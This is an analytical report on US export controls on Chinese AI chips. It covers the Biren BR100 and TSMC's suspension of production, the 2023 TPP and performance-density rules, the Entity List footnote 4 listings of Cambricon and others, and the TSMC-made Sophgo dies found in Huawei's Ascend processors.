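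Biren's figure of 576 GB/s left out the fastest connection in the BR100, the 896 GB/s link between its two dies. Under the regulation, this link counted if each die was an "integrated circuit", because it then carried data from one chip to another, but not if the term meant the finished package, which made the link internal wiring. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rule did not specify which meaning applied.

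| What the exporter measures | Processing score | Links (GB/s) | Above both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 package, eight BLinks | 16,384 | 640 | Yes |
| BR100 package, seven BLinks | 16,384 | 576 | No |
| BR104 package | 8,192 | 384 | No |
| One die, with its link to a second die | 8,192 | 1,280 | Yes |

The last row also affects the BR104, because its single die still contained the circuitry for connecting to a second die, though Biren had left that circuitry inactive. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the specified transfer rate, so a link that software could switch back on would probably count. Biren would have a stronger case if the link were permanently disabled, but SemiAnalysis doubted that the US government could check whether it was.

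SemiAnalysis also thought that Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart and build BR100s from the dies, or do the packaging themselves if TSMC sent finished wafers. The control list did cover wafers, although SemiAnalysis saw no guidance on them in the rule. Under a note in the list, exporters had to judge a wafer, finished or unfinished, by the same limits once its function was settled. But the note did not specify whether to count the links of each die or those of the product it would go into.

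### TSMC stops production

Biren concluded that the rule did not cover its chips, but TSMC suspended production anyway, according to Bloomberg News' *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (October 25, 2022). TSMC had not yet decided whether the chips reached the US limits. It was reacting partly to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100.

This account came from one unnamed person. TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules, and the Commerce Department declined to discuss individual companies. But two weeks later TechNode also reported that TSMC had suspended work because it was unsure about Biren's chips, and that Biren hoped TSMC would make the redesigned version.

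About a week after the suspension, Biren was planning to lay off a third of its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions*. The article relied on a Taiwanese news site that cited unnamed sources, so the evidence for the layoffs is weaker than the evidence for the suspension. Biren had reason to cut costs, since it had been seeking new funds that year at a valuation of $2.7 billion and only a foreign foundry could make its chip.

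### The cost of being wrong

TSMC had little to gain by giving Biren the benefit of the doubt. A foundry in this position can compare the profit from a customer with the expected cost of a violation:

continue only if profit > probability of a violation × cost of a violation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small customer brings in $20 million of profit and a violation would cost the foundry $1 billion. The foundry should stop shipping the customer's chip once it sees more than a 2% chance that BIS would consider the chip covered. Its lawyers could be 95% sure that the chip was legal and still advise against shipping it.

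The real amounts were probably at least as lopsided. Biren's revenue in 2022 was only 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, according to Caixin Global (2025), so it had barely begun selling. TSMC's revenue that year was about $76 billion. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, even for an honest mistake, but the greater danger for TSMC was losing access to American machines and spare parts. TSMC could also resume production later if BIS cleared the chip, but it could not retrieve chips already delivered.

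A foundry also knows less about a chip's performance than its customer. It has the full layout, but the customer chooses the clock speed and can enable or disable parts of the chip after delivery. Biren's published performance assumed a clock of 1 GHz, which SemiAnalysis noted could easily change. A signed statement would not have removed the foundry's risk. BIS drafted a model certificate to help companies work out whether an item was subject to the new rule, but warned that it did not consider the certificate alone to be comprehensive due diligence.

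Under another part of the October rule, even a chip below both limits could need a license if the supplier knew it would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Biren advertised 0.256 petaflops of 32-bit performance for the BR100, so about 780 of them in that space would have reached the 32-bit threshold, and a customer building a large AI cluster could easily want that many.

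BIS might have reduced the uncertainty by answering questions quickly, but it had many to answer. At a public briefing on October 13, Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary for export administration, mentioned more than 100 written questions and warned that there would not be time for all of them.

One commenter later told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule was so complex that businesses would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade as a precaution. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it agreed with another commenter that the performance calculation was ambiguous. That commenter had pointed out that the calculation depended on counting "operations", a term the rule did not define and chip companies used in different ways.

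Whether TSMC over-complied depends on the meaning of "integrated circuit". If BIS measured each die, TSMC was obeying the law. If it measured the package, the BR104 was far below the link limit, and TSMC gave up business that needed no license under the performance rule. Either way, Biren lost its foundry and had no license denial to appeal, because TSMC had made a commercial decision. The US government got a broader restriction than the rule's text might have supported, without having to decide what the term meant. But BIS had less control over where the restriction ended. It had said it wanted focused controls that left civilian trade alone, and a cautious foundry has no particular reason to draw the line in the same place.

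### The limits of October 2023

BIS rewrote 3A090 a year later and dropped the limit on input-output transfer rate, so a designer could no longer escape the control by slowing a chip's links to other chips. In one reply to public comments, BIS said it had kept the transfer rate, but the new control text contains no such test, and the National Law Review also described the limit as removed.

The new entry used two measurements. Total processing performance (TPP) replaced the old product of TOPS and bit length, with a definition of what to count:

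TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

A multiply-and-add step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most of an AI chip's work consists of these steps. Chip makers usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Biren's figure of 2,048 TOPS already followed this convention, so the BR100's TPP was the same as its old score, 16,384.

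Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. It counts only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most foundries adopted at around 16 nm. The BR100's two dies had a combined area of 1,074 square millimeters:

16,384 ÷ 1,074 ≈ 15.3

BIS divided the controlled chips into two classes. The more powerful class, 3A090.a, covered chips with either of these:

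- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

The lower class, 3A090.b, covered chips with either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could send chips in the lower class to China without an ordinary license if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. This exception did not override the Entity List or the restrictions on military users. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt from 3A090 if their TPP was below 4,800.

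The BR100 was in the upper class on its TPP alone, whether it had eight links, seven or none. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise get around a per-chip limit by buying more, smaller chips. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same. The table applies the new test to Biren's products and to three invented data-center chips.

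| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 | 16,384 | 1,074 | 15.3 | 3A090.a |
| BR104 | 8,192 | 537 | 15.3 | 3A090.a |
| A quarter of a BR100 | 4,096 | 269 | 15.3 | 3A090.a |
| The same TPP on a larger die | 4,096 | 800 | 5.1 | 3A090.b |
| A twelfth of a BR100 | 1,365 | 90 | 15.3 | Neither |

A designer could still get below the limits, but only with a very small chip or one that used its silicon poorly. A customer would have to connect twelve of the smallest chips in the table to replace one BR100. The larger die would cost more to make than the quarter-size chip for the same computing power.

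The change also extended the controls to Nvidia's A800, because link speed no longer exempted a chip, and to the RTX 4090, because its TPP was above 4,800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China with slightly lower processing performance. Nvidia had again designed a product to fit the rule, but this time it had to reduce the computing power that BIS wanted to limit.

BIS also extended the license requirement to many countries beyond China where it saw a risk of diversion. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The new limits made little difference to Biren, because BIS added it to the Entity List the same month with a footnote 4 designation, which restricted foundry work on its chips regardless of their performance.

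### Biren after TSMC

Biren survived the loss of its foundry. It sells three AI chips, the BR106, BR110 and BR166, which it launched between 2023 and 2025, according to Caixin Global. It also kept the idea of joining two computing dies in one package. The manufacturer of these chips is less clear. Tom's Hardware wrote that Biren had emphasized domestic supply chains since its listing. SMIC is the most likely manufacturer of any advanced dies Biren buys in China, but this is an inference from the lack of alternatives.

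Biren's revenue grew to 336.8 million yuan in 2024 but was only 58.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Chipmaker Biren Aims For $623M Hong Kong IPO*. The company was still losing money and needed outside funds for research. It listed in Hong Kong on January 2, 2026, and raised $717 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares, sold at HK$19.60, closed their first day at HK$34.46, a gain of 76%. US restrictions had not deterred investors, and the Chinese government's support for domestic chips helped attract them.

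In the first half of 2026, Biren's revenue rose by 1,998% to $183.9 million, and its net loss narrowed to $56.1 million. Blackwood (2026), in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%*, noted that the percentage looked dramatic mainly because Biren had started from so little. But revenue in those six months was also about 3.7 times the total for all of 2024, so the growth was real even without the weak first half of 2025 as the baseline.

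Export controls contributed to this growth. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* linked it to the departure of Nvidia and AMD from the Chinese market. The performance limits that had cut Biren off from its foundry also kept its strongest competitors from selling their best chips to its customers. Biren now had to make enough chips to meet demand. In July 2026 it sought another $900 million, and Cao (2026), in *China’s Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*, reported that 60% would go toward commercializing and mass-producing its next generation of processors. The first of these, the BR20X, was due in 2026 and was still moving toward commercialization in September.

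Biren has also returned to fast links between processors, the feature it cut back in 2022. *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based ‘supernodes’ to match Nvidia* (Cao, 2026) describes an optical system that connects more than 1,000 of the company's processor cards. Fast links let a customer make up for weaker individual chips by using more of them, but Biren then needs more dies from its foundry for the same computing power.

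## Cambricon and the blacklisting of AI chip designers

Under the October 2022 limits, TSMC could still make fairly powerful AI processors for Chinese companies. The Beijing designer Cambricon Technologies advertised 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its Siyuan 290 data-center chip. Its processing score was therefore 4,096, below the limit of 4,800, so TSMC needed no license under the performance rule to send it to China. On December 16, 2022, BIS put Cambricon on the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation. From then on, TSMC needed a license for any chip it made for Cambricon, regardless of performance.

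### How footnote 4 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created footnote 4 as part of the October 2022 controls, and its wording closely follows footnote 1, the mark for Huawei. Under the current text, the item must again have the required connection to American software, technology or factory equipment, and the supplier must know that a footnote 4 company is involved in the sale or in the product the item is for. The list of software and technology codes at first had 18 entries, the 16 from Huawei's 2020 list and two for encryption, and BIS has since lengthened it to 26.

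Neither condition depends on what the item can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), gives the scope of footnote 4 as "any item", while the advanced-computing rule covers only certain classes of chips and computers. A foundry with American machines therefore needs a license to make even a simple camera chip for Cambricon. A South Korean company also needs one to sell Cambricon memory chips from a plant with American equipment.

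The license policy for Cambricon is also stricter than Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some 4G items for Huawei case by case and allows the usual license exceptions for foreign-made goods under footnote 1. Its footnote 4 provision has neither allowance and leaves the review policy to each company's Entity List entry. Cambricon's entry sets a presumption of denial for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

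### The December 2022 listing

BIS added 36 organizations to the Entity List that day and designated 21 of them under footnote 4, describing those 21 as major AI chip research, manufacturing and sales entities. Ten of the 21 had Cambricon in their names, including the parent company and subsidiaries in Hong Kong, Nanjing and Xi'an. Most of the others belonged to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense electronics company.

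The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) gave two grounds for listing the 21. They had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernization, and they either were government organizations that supported the Chinese military and defense industry or had close ties to such organizations. BIS stated these grounds for the whole group, without describing any purchase by Cambricon or naming a military customer. It was more specific about seven other organizations in the same rule, citing work on hypersonic flight and ballistic missiles.

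Cambricon's founders came from the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute that BIS listed at the same time as Cambricon. This link to the state does not prove that the army used Cambricon's chips, but BIS did not have to publish such proof. The regulation requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

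China's Ministry of Commerce objected the same day, saying that the US had stretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and engaged in "market distortion and economic hegemony", according to *US turns to 'entity list' again after running short of cards* (2022) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry promised to protect the companies' rights but announced no specific countermeasure. China had also just opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the US chip controls. Han Xiaomin, an industry consultant in Beijing, told the newspaper that the licensing policy amounted to a "presumption of guilt". The complaint has some force, since there was no published allegation specific to Cambricon.

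### Biren and Moore Threads

On October 17, 2023, BIS used footnote 4 against two more AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads. It listed 13 entities, seven with Biren in their names, three with Moore Thread and three with neither. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads in 2020. The company designs graphics processors for gaming as well as AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave different reasons this time. Its *Entity List Additions* (2023) noted that the companies were developing advanced computing chips, which could provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. BIS did not accuse either company of buying American goods for the military or of having military ties. Designing such chips was enough to justify a listing, and the same reasoning could apply to almost any Chinese AI chip designer.

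The listing also covered products that had little to do with this concern. Moore Threads advertised about 14.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second for its S80 gaming card, or a TPP of about 461. The lowest threshold in the performance rule BIS announced the same day was 1,600. A foreign foundry still needed a license to make the S80's chip for Moore Threads.

BIS said foundries would need a license before sending chips to the listed companies or to parties acting on their behalf, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023). The 2022 rule had already imposed this requirement for Cambricon, but its explanation referred only to items subject to the EAR, without mentioning foundries. Goods already in transit on October 17 could still be delivered under the old terms if they arrived before November 16, but this exception did not cover wafers still in production.

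### What Cambricon lost

Cambricon first became known for an AI processor design that Huawei licensed for its Kirin 970 phone chip in 2017. Huawei later switched to its own design, and Cambricon concentrated on server chips. TSMC made Cambricon's earlier server chips on a 16 nm process. The Siyuan 290, launched in 2021, used TSMC's 7 nm process and 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce (2025).

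In *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, published by the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, Lin wrote that the listing would force TSMC to stop its 16 nm service for Cambricon. Lin added that Cambricon would be unable to find a foundry outside China for its 7 nm chip or to update its design software. The South China Morning Post reported that a Cambricon executive told investors the company was still reading the documents and assessing the impact.

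SMIC in China apparently manufactures Cambricon's newer chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to press reports and analysts. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's own new factories to free up capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, whose chips were popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

As written, footnote 4 also applies to SMIC, because SMIC's plants contain American machines, the rule covers transfers within China, and SMIC would know who had ordered the chips. But BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and had since restricted its access to advanced American tools. SMIC therefore had much less to lose than TSMC by supplying a listed customer, and it had the Chinese government's support.

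### Losses, cuts and a return to profit

Cambricon was losing money before the listing. In 2022 it lost 1.26 billion yuan on revenue of 729 million. Revenue fell slightly in 2023, to 709 million yuan, and about 85% of it came from computing clusters that Cambricon built, mostly for projects backed by local governments. The company cut research and development spending from 1.52 billion yuan to 1.12 billion and reduced its research staff by more than a third. A share sale in the spring of 2023 raised about 1.7 billion yuan. US export controls did not stop Chinese investors from financing the company while it looked for a new way to make its chips.

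Cambricon's turnaround came late in 2024. Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q3 2025 earnings summary* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at 4.61 billion yuan, up 2,386% from a year earlier, which implies only about 185 million yuan in the same months of 2024. Revenue for all of 2024 was 1.17 billion yuan, so about 84% of it came in the fourth quarter.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit or loss (billion yuan) | Market value (billion yuan, approximate) |
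|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.73 | −1.26 | 22 at year-end |
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 | 56 at year-end |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 | 275 at year-end |
| 2025 | 6.50 | 2.06 | 570 at year-end |
| 2026, first nine months | 9.53 | 3.71 | 608 on October 26 |

Cambricon made its first annual profit in 2025. Research spending grew by 9% that year but fell from 91% of revenue to 18%, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). Net profit fell quarter on quarter in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025, then rose to 1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and a record 1.4 billion in the third.

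Cambricon's market value passed 1 trillion yuan when its stock peaked on June 30, 2026 (Zheng, 2026, *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*). By late October the company had lost about 40% of that value but was still worth more than 25 times as much as at the end of 2022.

Cambricon's output is harder to establish. Goldman Sachs estimated that the company would make 142,000 AI chips in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, 2025), but there are no comparable estimates for earlier years. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make about 500,000 in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warned that low yields at SMIC and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep the company from reaching that target.

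Cambricon's revenue suggests that sales are running well below that target. If the 2025 estimate is right, the company earned roughly 46,000 yuan per chip that year:

6.50 billion ÷ 142,000 ≈ 45,800 yuan

At the same average, revenue of 9.53 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 would mean sales of about 208,000 chips. The real number could be higher if Cambricon sold more of its cheaper models, and it may also have made many chips it had not yet sold.

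Cambricon itself expects much faster growth. Its target is at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028, according to Zheng (2026) in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. To meet it, the company would have to average about 10 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026, nearly three times its quarterly record.

### Why Cambricon recovered

Leftover chips from TSMC can explain very little of the recovery. Cambricon's entire inventory had a book value of about 99 million yuan at the end of 2023. Companies write down old stock, so the chips may have been worth more, and a distributor could have held others. But 2025 revenue was more than 60 times the inventory's book value.

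Cambricon has since added to its stock rather than drawing down an old reserve. Between the start of 2026 and the end of September, its inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan to 11.67 billion, and its advance payments to suppliers rose from 745 million to 3.04 billion. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (Li, 2026) links both increases to purchasing and supply arrangements. The company may be preparing for larger sales or protecting itself against another loss of supply.

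That leaves manufacturing in China as the most likely source of the chips. Without it, Cambricon would have had almost nothing to sell, regardless of demand. Domestic production also limited growth, because Cambricon had to compete with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* (2025) cited a reported yield of 20% for the Siyuan 590 and 690, meaning that four in five dies were unusable.

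Because the US limited Nvidia's sales to China, Cambricon gained customers who might otherwise have bought better chips. Caixin's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) named the export controls, along with rapid adoption of AI by businesses, as a driver of growth at Cambricon and two rivals. The timing suggests that the limits of 2022 and 2023 mattered more than later ones. In April 2025 the US began to require a license for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. By then Cambricon had taken in 1.11 billion yuan of revenue in the first quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2024. The H20 restriction may have added to its later sales, but it came too late to start the recovery.

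The Chinese government encouraged companies to buy domestic chips. Caixin's *Cambricon Books Another Booming Quarter as Domestic Chip Orders Soar* (2025) attributed a thirteenfold rise in Cambricon's quarterly revenue partly to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. According to Tom's Hardware headlines collected in 3DTested's *Cambricon*, China started a list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers that included Cambricon and Huawei but not Nvidia.

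Direct subsidies mattered less by this stage. Cambricon's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度報告* (2026), lists 123 million yuan in government grants among one-off items for the first nine months, or about 3% of net profit. The figure excludes any grants the company treats as part of its regular business, as well as the value of customers who buy Cambricon's chips because officials prefer them.

The accounts do not distinguish that customer from one who could not get Nvidia's chips. Other designers also grew quickly, which suggests that much of the demand had little to do with Cambricon itself. Revenue at Moore Threads rose by 147% in the first half of 2026, and Enflame, another Chinese designer, reported a rise of 1,475% in the first quarter, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Footnote 4 had forced Cambricon to find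 a Chinese manufacturer, and the controls on Nvidia then helped make the switch profitable.

### Control by name and control by performance

Both kinds of control apply to a powerful chip from a listed company, but they differ in most other cases. The table shows how each applies to a foreign foundry that uses American equipment, under the rules at the end of 2023, before BIS added further duties for foundries.

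| Chinese customer and chip | Performance rule | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon, AI chip above the limits | License | License |
| Cambricon, simple 16 nm chip | No license | License |
| Unlisted start-up, AI chip above the limits | License | No license |
| Unlisted start-up, AI chip just below the limits | No license | No license |
| Unlisted company ordering a simple chip on Cambricon's behalf | No license | License, if the foundry knows |

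A listed designer cannot escape footnote 4 by changing its chip. Removing one of the BR100's links might have gotten Biren below the 2022 limits, but after October 2023 no redesign would have helped. The foundry's task is also simpler, because it has to identify its customer rather than work out a chip's clock speed or decide which links count. However, BIS also blocks chips it has no particular reason to fear, such as gaming processors. Footnote 4 also doesn't apply to a company until BIS lists it, and BIS listed Biren fourteen months after the company announced the BR100.

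Control by name is weakest against new companies. The performance rule covers a start-up's first chip even if no US official has heard of the company, whereas footnote 4 applies only after officials have noticed the company, collected evidence and voted. PXW Semiconductor, founded in 2021, was not added to the Entity List until the December 2022 rule, which cited the risk that it would pass goods to a listed party. Lin's sources said that a senior Huawei executive was behind its management.

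A listed company that only changes its name remains subject to the restrictions, but a supplier's screening software may miss the new name. BIS therefore publishes aliases and addresses. The entry for Cambricon's Kunshan subsidiary has seven aliases, several of which use "Cambrian", another English version of the name.

A new subsidiary is a separate legal entity and may not be on the list. The foundry still needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to the listed parent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can warn a supplier that a customer is acting as a front. Both safeguards depend on someone discovering the connection. The suspended rule on affiliates at least 50% owned by listed companies would help with subsidiaries, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Even that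 rule would not cover a company that former Cambricon engineers founded with their own money.

BIS has since made it harder for unknown designers to benefit from not being listed. In January 2025 it told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips exceeded the performance limits, with easier terms for designers that BIS had approved or authorized. A November 2026 rule left foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption for other designers' chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

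## Sophgo and the TSMC-made dies in Huawei's AI processors

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China, that was not on the Entity List. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor, and press reports soon traced the die to Sophgo's order. Close to three million of these dies probably reached Huawei, although TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020.

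### The order and the teardown

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910 of 2019. Its package held one computing die, one die for input and output, four memory chips and two blank pieces for stability, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The 2020 rules ended that work. When the 910B came out, press reports named SMIC as the manufacturer.

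Sophgo sold its own AI chips and had ties to Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. According to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters report, two unnamed people said that Huawei gave Sophgo its chip designs after sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed them on to TSMC. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) dated the deliveries to 2023 and 2024. It wrote that Sophgo had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers, a figure it took from SemiAnalysis, as if they were for its own products.

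TechInsights buys finished chips, opens them and examines the circuitry under microscopes. This can identify the foundry because each manufacturer's process produces transistors and wiring with characteristic dimensions and materials. TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it analyzed the 910B's package and die in 2024 and completed its first analyses of the newer 910C in August 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 910C also contained TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

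The teardown could show who had made the die but not who had ordered it, and the link to a customer came from TSMC. In October 2024 TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have ended up with a restricted company or in that company's product. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose chip "matched" the one in the teardown, according to a Reuters report relayed in Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

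Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, said it complied with US export controls and gave TSMC a detailed report of its own investigation. If the match is right, Huawei almost certainly knew the design before TSMC made it, because Huawei had to design the package, the memory connections and the software around this particular die. Another company could in theory have bought the dies from Sophgo and resold them, but it is hard to see how Huawei could have built its main AI processor from parts it happened to find on the market.

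The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and 15 other entities to the Entity List in January 2025. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), accused Sophgo and other AI companies of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's domestic production of advanced chips. The announcement did not mention Huawei, though BIS issued a rule the same day that made foundries check their customers more closely.

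The House committee calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a "shell entity" in a Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter. Both relied largely on Reuters and SemiAnalysis for the facts. "Shell" is also a loose description of a company with its own products, which probably made the order look more ordinary to TSMC.

### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The figure was based on the maximum legal penalty of twice the value of the transactions, according to the report as carried by the South China Morning Post, *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. That fits the estimate that the order was worth $500 million.

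A settlement could be much smaller. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company agreed to the penalty in June 2026 over sales to Huawei. Bosch's penalty was half the value of the sales, or a quarter of the maximum penalty. The same ratio would give TSMC a penalty of about $250 million, though a single settlement is weak evidence of what TSMC would pay.

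No penalty against TSMC had become public by mid-November 2026. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC wrote that it was still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents, and it listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The House committee still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential" on August 6, 2026. On November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended their record on chip smuggling in a joint statement, citing charges against 17 defendants and an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the previous administration. They did not mention TSMC, although a billion-dollar settlement with the world's largest foundry would have strengthened their case.

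TSMC could easily afford the full amount, which was less than three days' revenue in the second quarter of 2026. As in the Biren case, TSMC had more to fear from losing access to American equipment, but there is no public sign that BIS has considered such a ban, which would also stop production for Nvidia, Apple and most other large American chip designers.

### How many dies reached Huawei

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. Reuters did not report how he arrived at the number. SemiAnalysis published a similar total of more than 2.9 million dies. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China also gives nearly three million, but it cites earlier work rather than presenting its own count.

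The size of the die allows a rough check. According to Epoch AI, each computing die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimeters, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a 30-centimeter wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, an assumed but realistic price, the order would work out as follows:

$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 wafers

50,000 × 80 = 4 million dies, good and bad

About 73% of the dies would have to work to give 2.9 million. That is plausible for a mature process, especially if Huawei could use dies with a few faulty cores switched off. The check shows only that SemiAnalysis's two figures are consistent. If the $500 million figure is wrong, the number of dies could be wrong too.

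Huawei's processor output shows whether three million dies is a large number. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025, including processors with dies from either TSMC or SMIC. The last column of the table converts these estimates into dies, counting one for each 910B and two for each 910C.

| Year | Ascend processors shipped | Of which 910C | Computing dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
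| 2024 | 507,000 | Less than half | 0.5–0.8 million |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 653,000 | About 1.5 million |
| Total | 1.31 million | | 2.0–2.2 million |

By these figures, TSMC's dies would have been enough for every Ascend processor that Huawei shipped in both years, with at least 700,000 left over. Some dies must have been lost in packaging, and SMIC was also making dies for the same processor in China, so TSMC's actual share was below 100%. SemiAnalysis described the stock as a "die bank" that supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased production, and wrote that Huawei's output would have been much lower without it.

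That conclusion is stronger for 2024 than for late 2025. In the same article, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei did not have enough high-bandwidth memory to finish them all. Extra dies from TSMC were therefore of little use by then unless Huawei also got more memory.

Estimates of Huawei's output also differ widely. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000 processors, very close to SemiAnalysis's. US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to the House committee's report. SemiAnalysis considered that number far too low. The officials may have left out processors built from stockpiled foreign dies, which would explain part of the difference. At 200,000 processors a year, three million dies would have lasted Huawei at least seven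 years.

Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies was running down by 2026. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected it to last at most nine months, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up its foreign logic dies and memory during 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million processors that year, about 430,000 of them 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. It expects most of the others to be Ascend 950s, newer processors that have smaller dies and depend much more on SMIC.

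### What a foundry can see in an order

TSMC could measure the area of Sophgo's die and count its transistors from the layout. A 665-square-millimeter die with the same transistor density as Biren's BR100 would have about 48 billion transistors. An engineer studying the layout could probably also recognize the repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits and the connections for high-bandwidth memory that are typical of AI processors. TSMC also knew how many wafers Sophgo was ordering.

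Area became a useful clue in November 2023, when the limits on performance density (TPP divided by die area) took effect. A data-center chip with a die of this size was outside the controls only if its density was below 3.2:

3.2 × 665 = 2,128 TPP

Biren's BR104 had a TPP of 8,192 on a smaller die made with the same generation of technology. If Sophgo described its chip as a data-center processor below the limits, it was claiming about a quarter of the BR104's performance from a die 24% larger. If it gave the performance usually quoted for the 910B, about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the chip's TPP was 5,120 and TSMC needed a license to send the die to any company in China. No public document shows which figures Sophgo gave.

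A low figure could have had innocent explanations. A server processor may use much of its area for memory and control circuits, and the rules treated chips for other uses more leniently. Sophgo could also have planned to run the chip slowly or with some cores switched off. In its report for 2025, TSMC wrote that foundries may be unable to independently verify the features and performance on which export controls depend. A foundry may not be able to verify the exact figure, but it can estimate from the layout what a chip could do at a normal clock speed, and an estimate would have been enough to raise questions here.

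TSMC had much less information about what happened after delivery. According to the House committee, the dies left TSMC unpackaged, so another company added the memory and finished the processor. TSMC could not tell from the wafers whether a package would contain one die or two, or whose name would be on it. Its information about the real customer came from Sophgo's orders, payments and answers to its questions. A foundry can ask its customer for buyers' names and sales records, but it cannot easily check them if the customer is lying.

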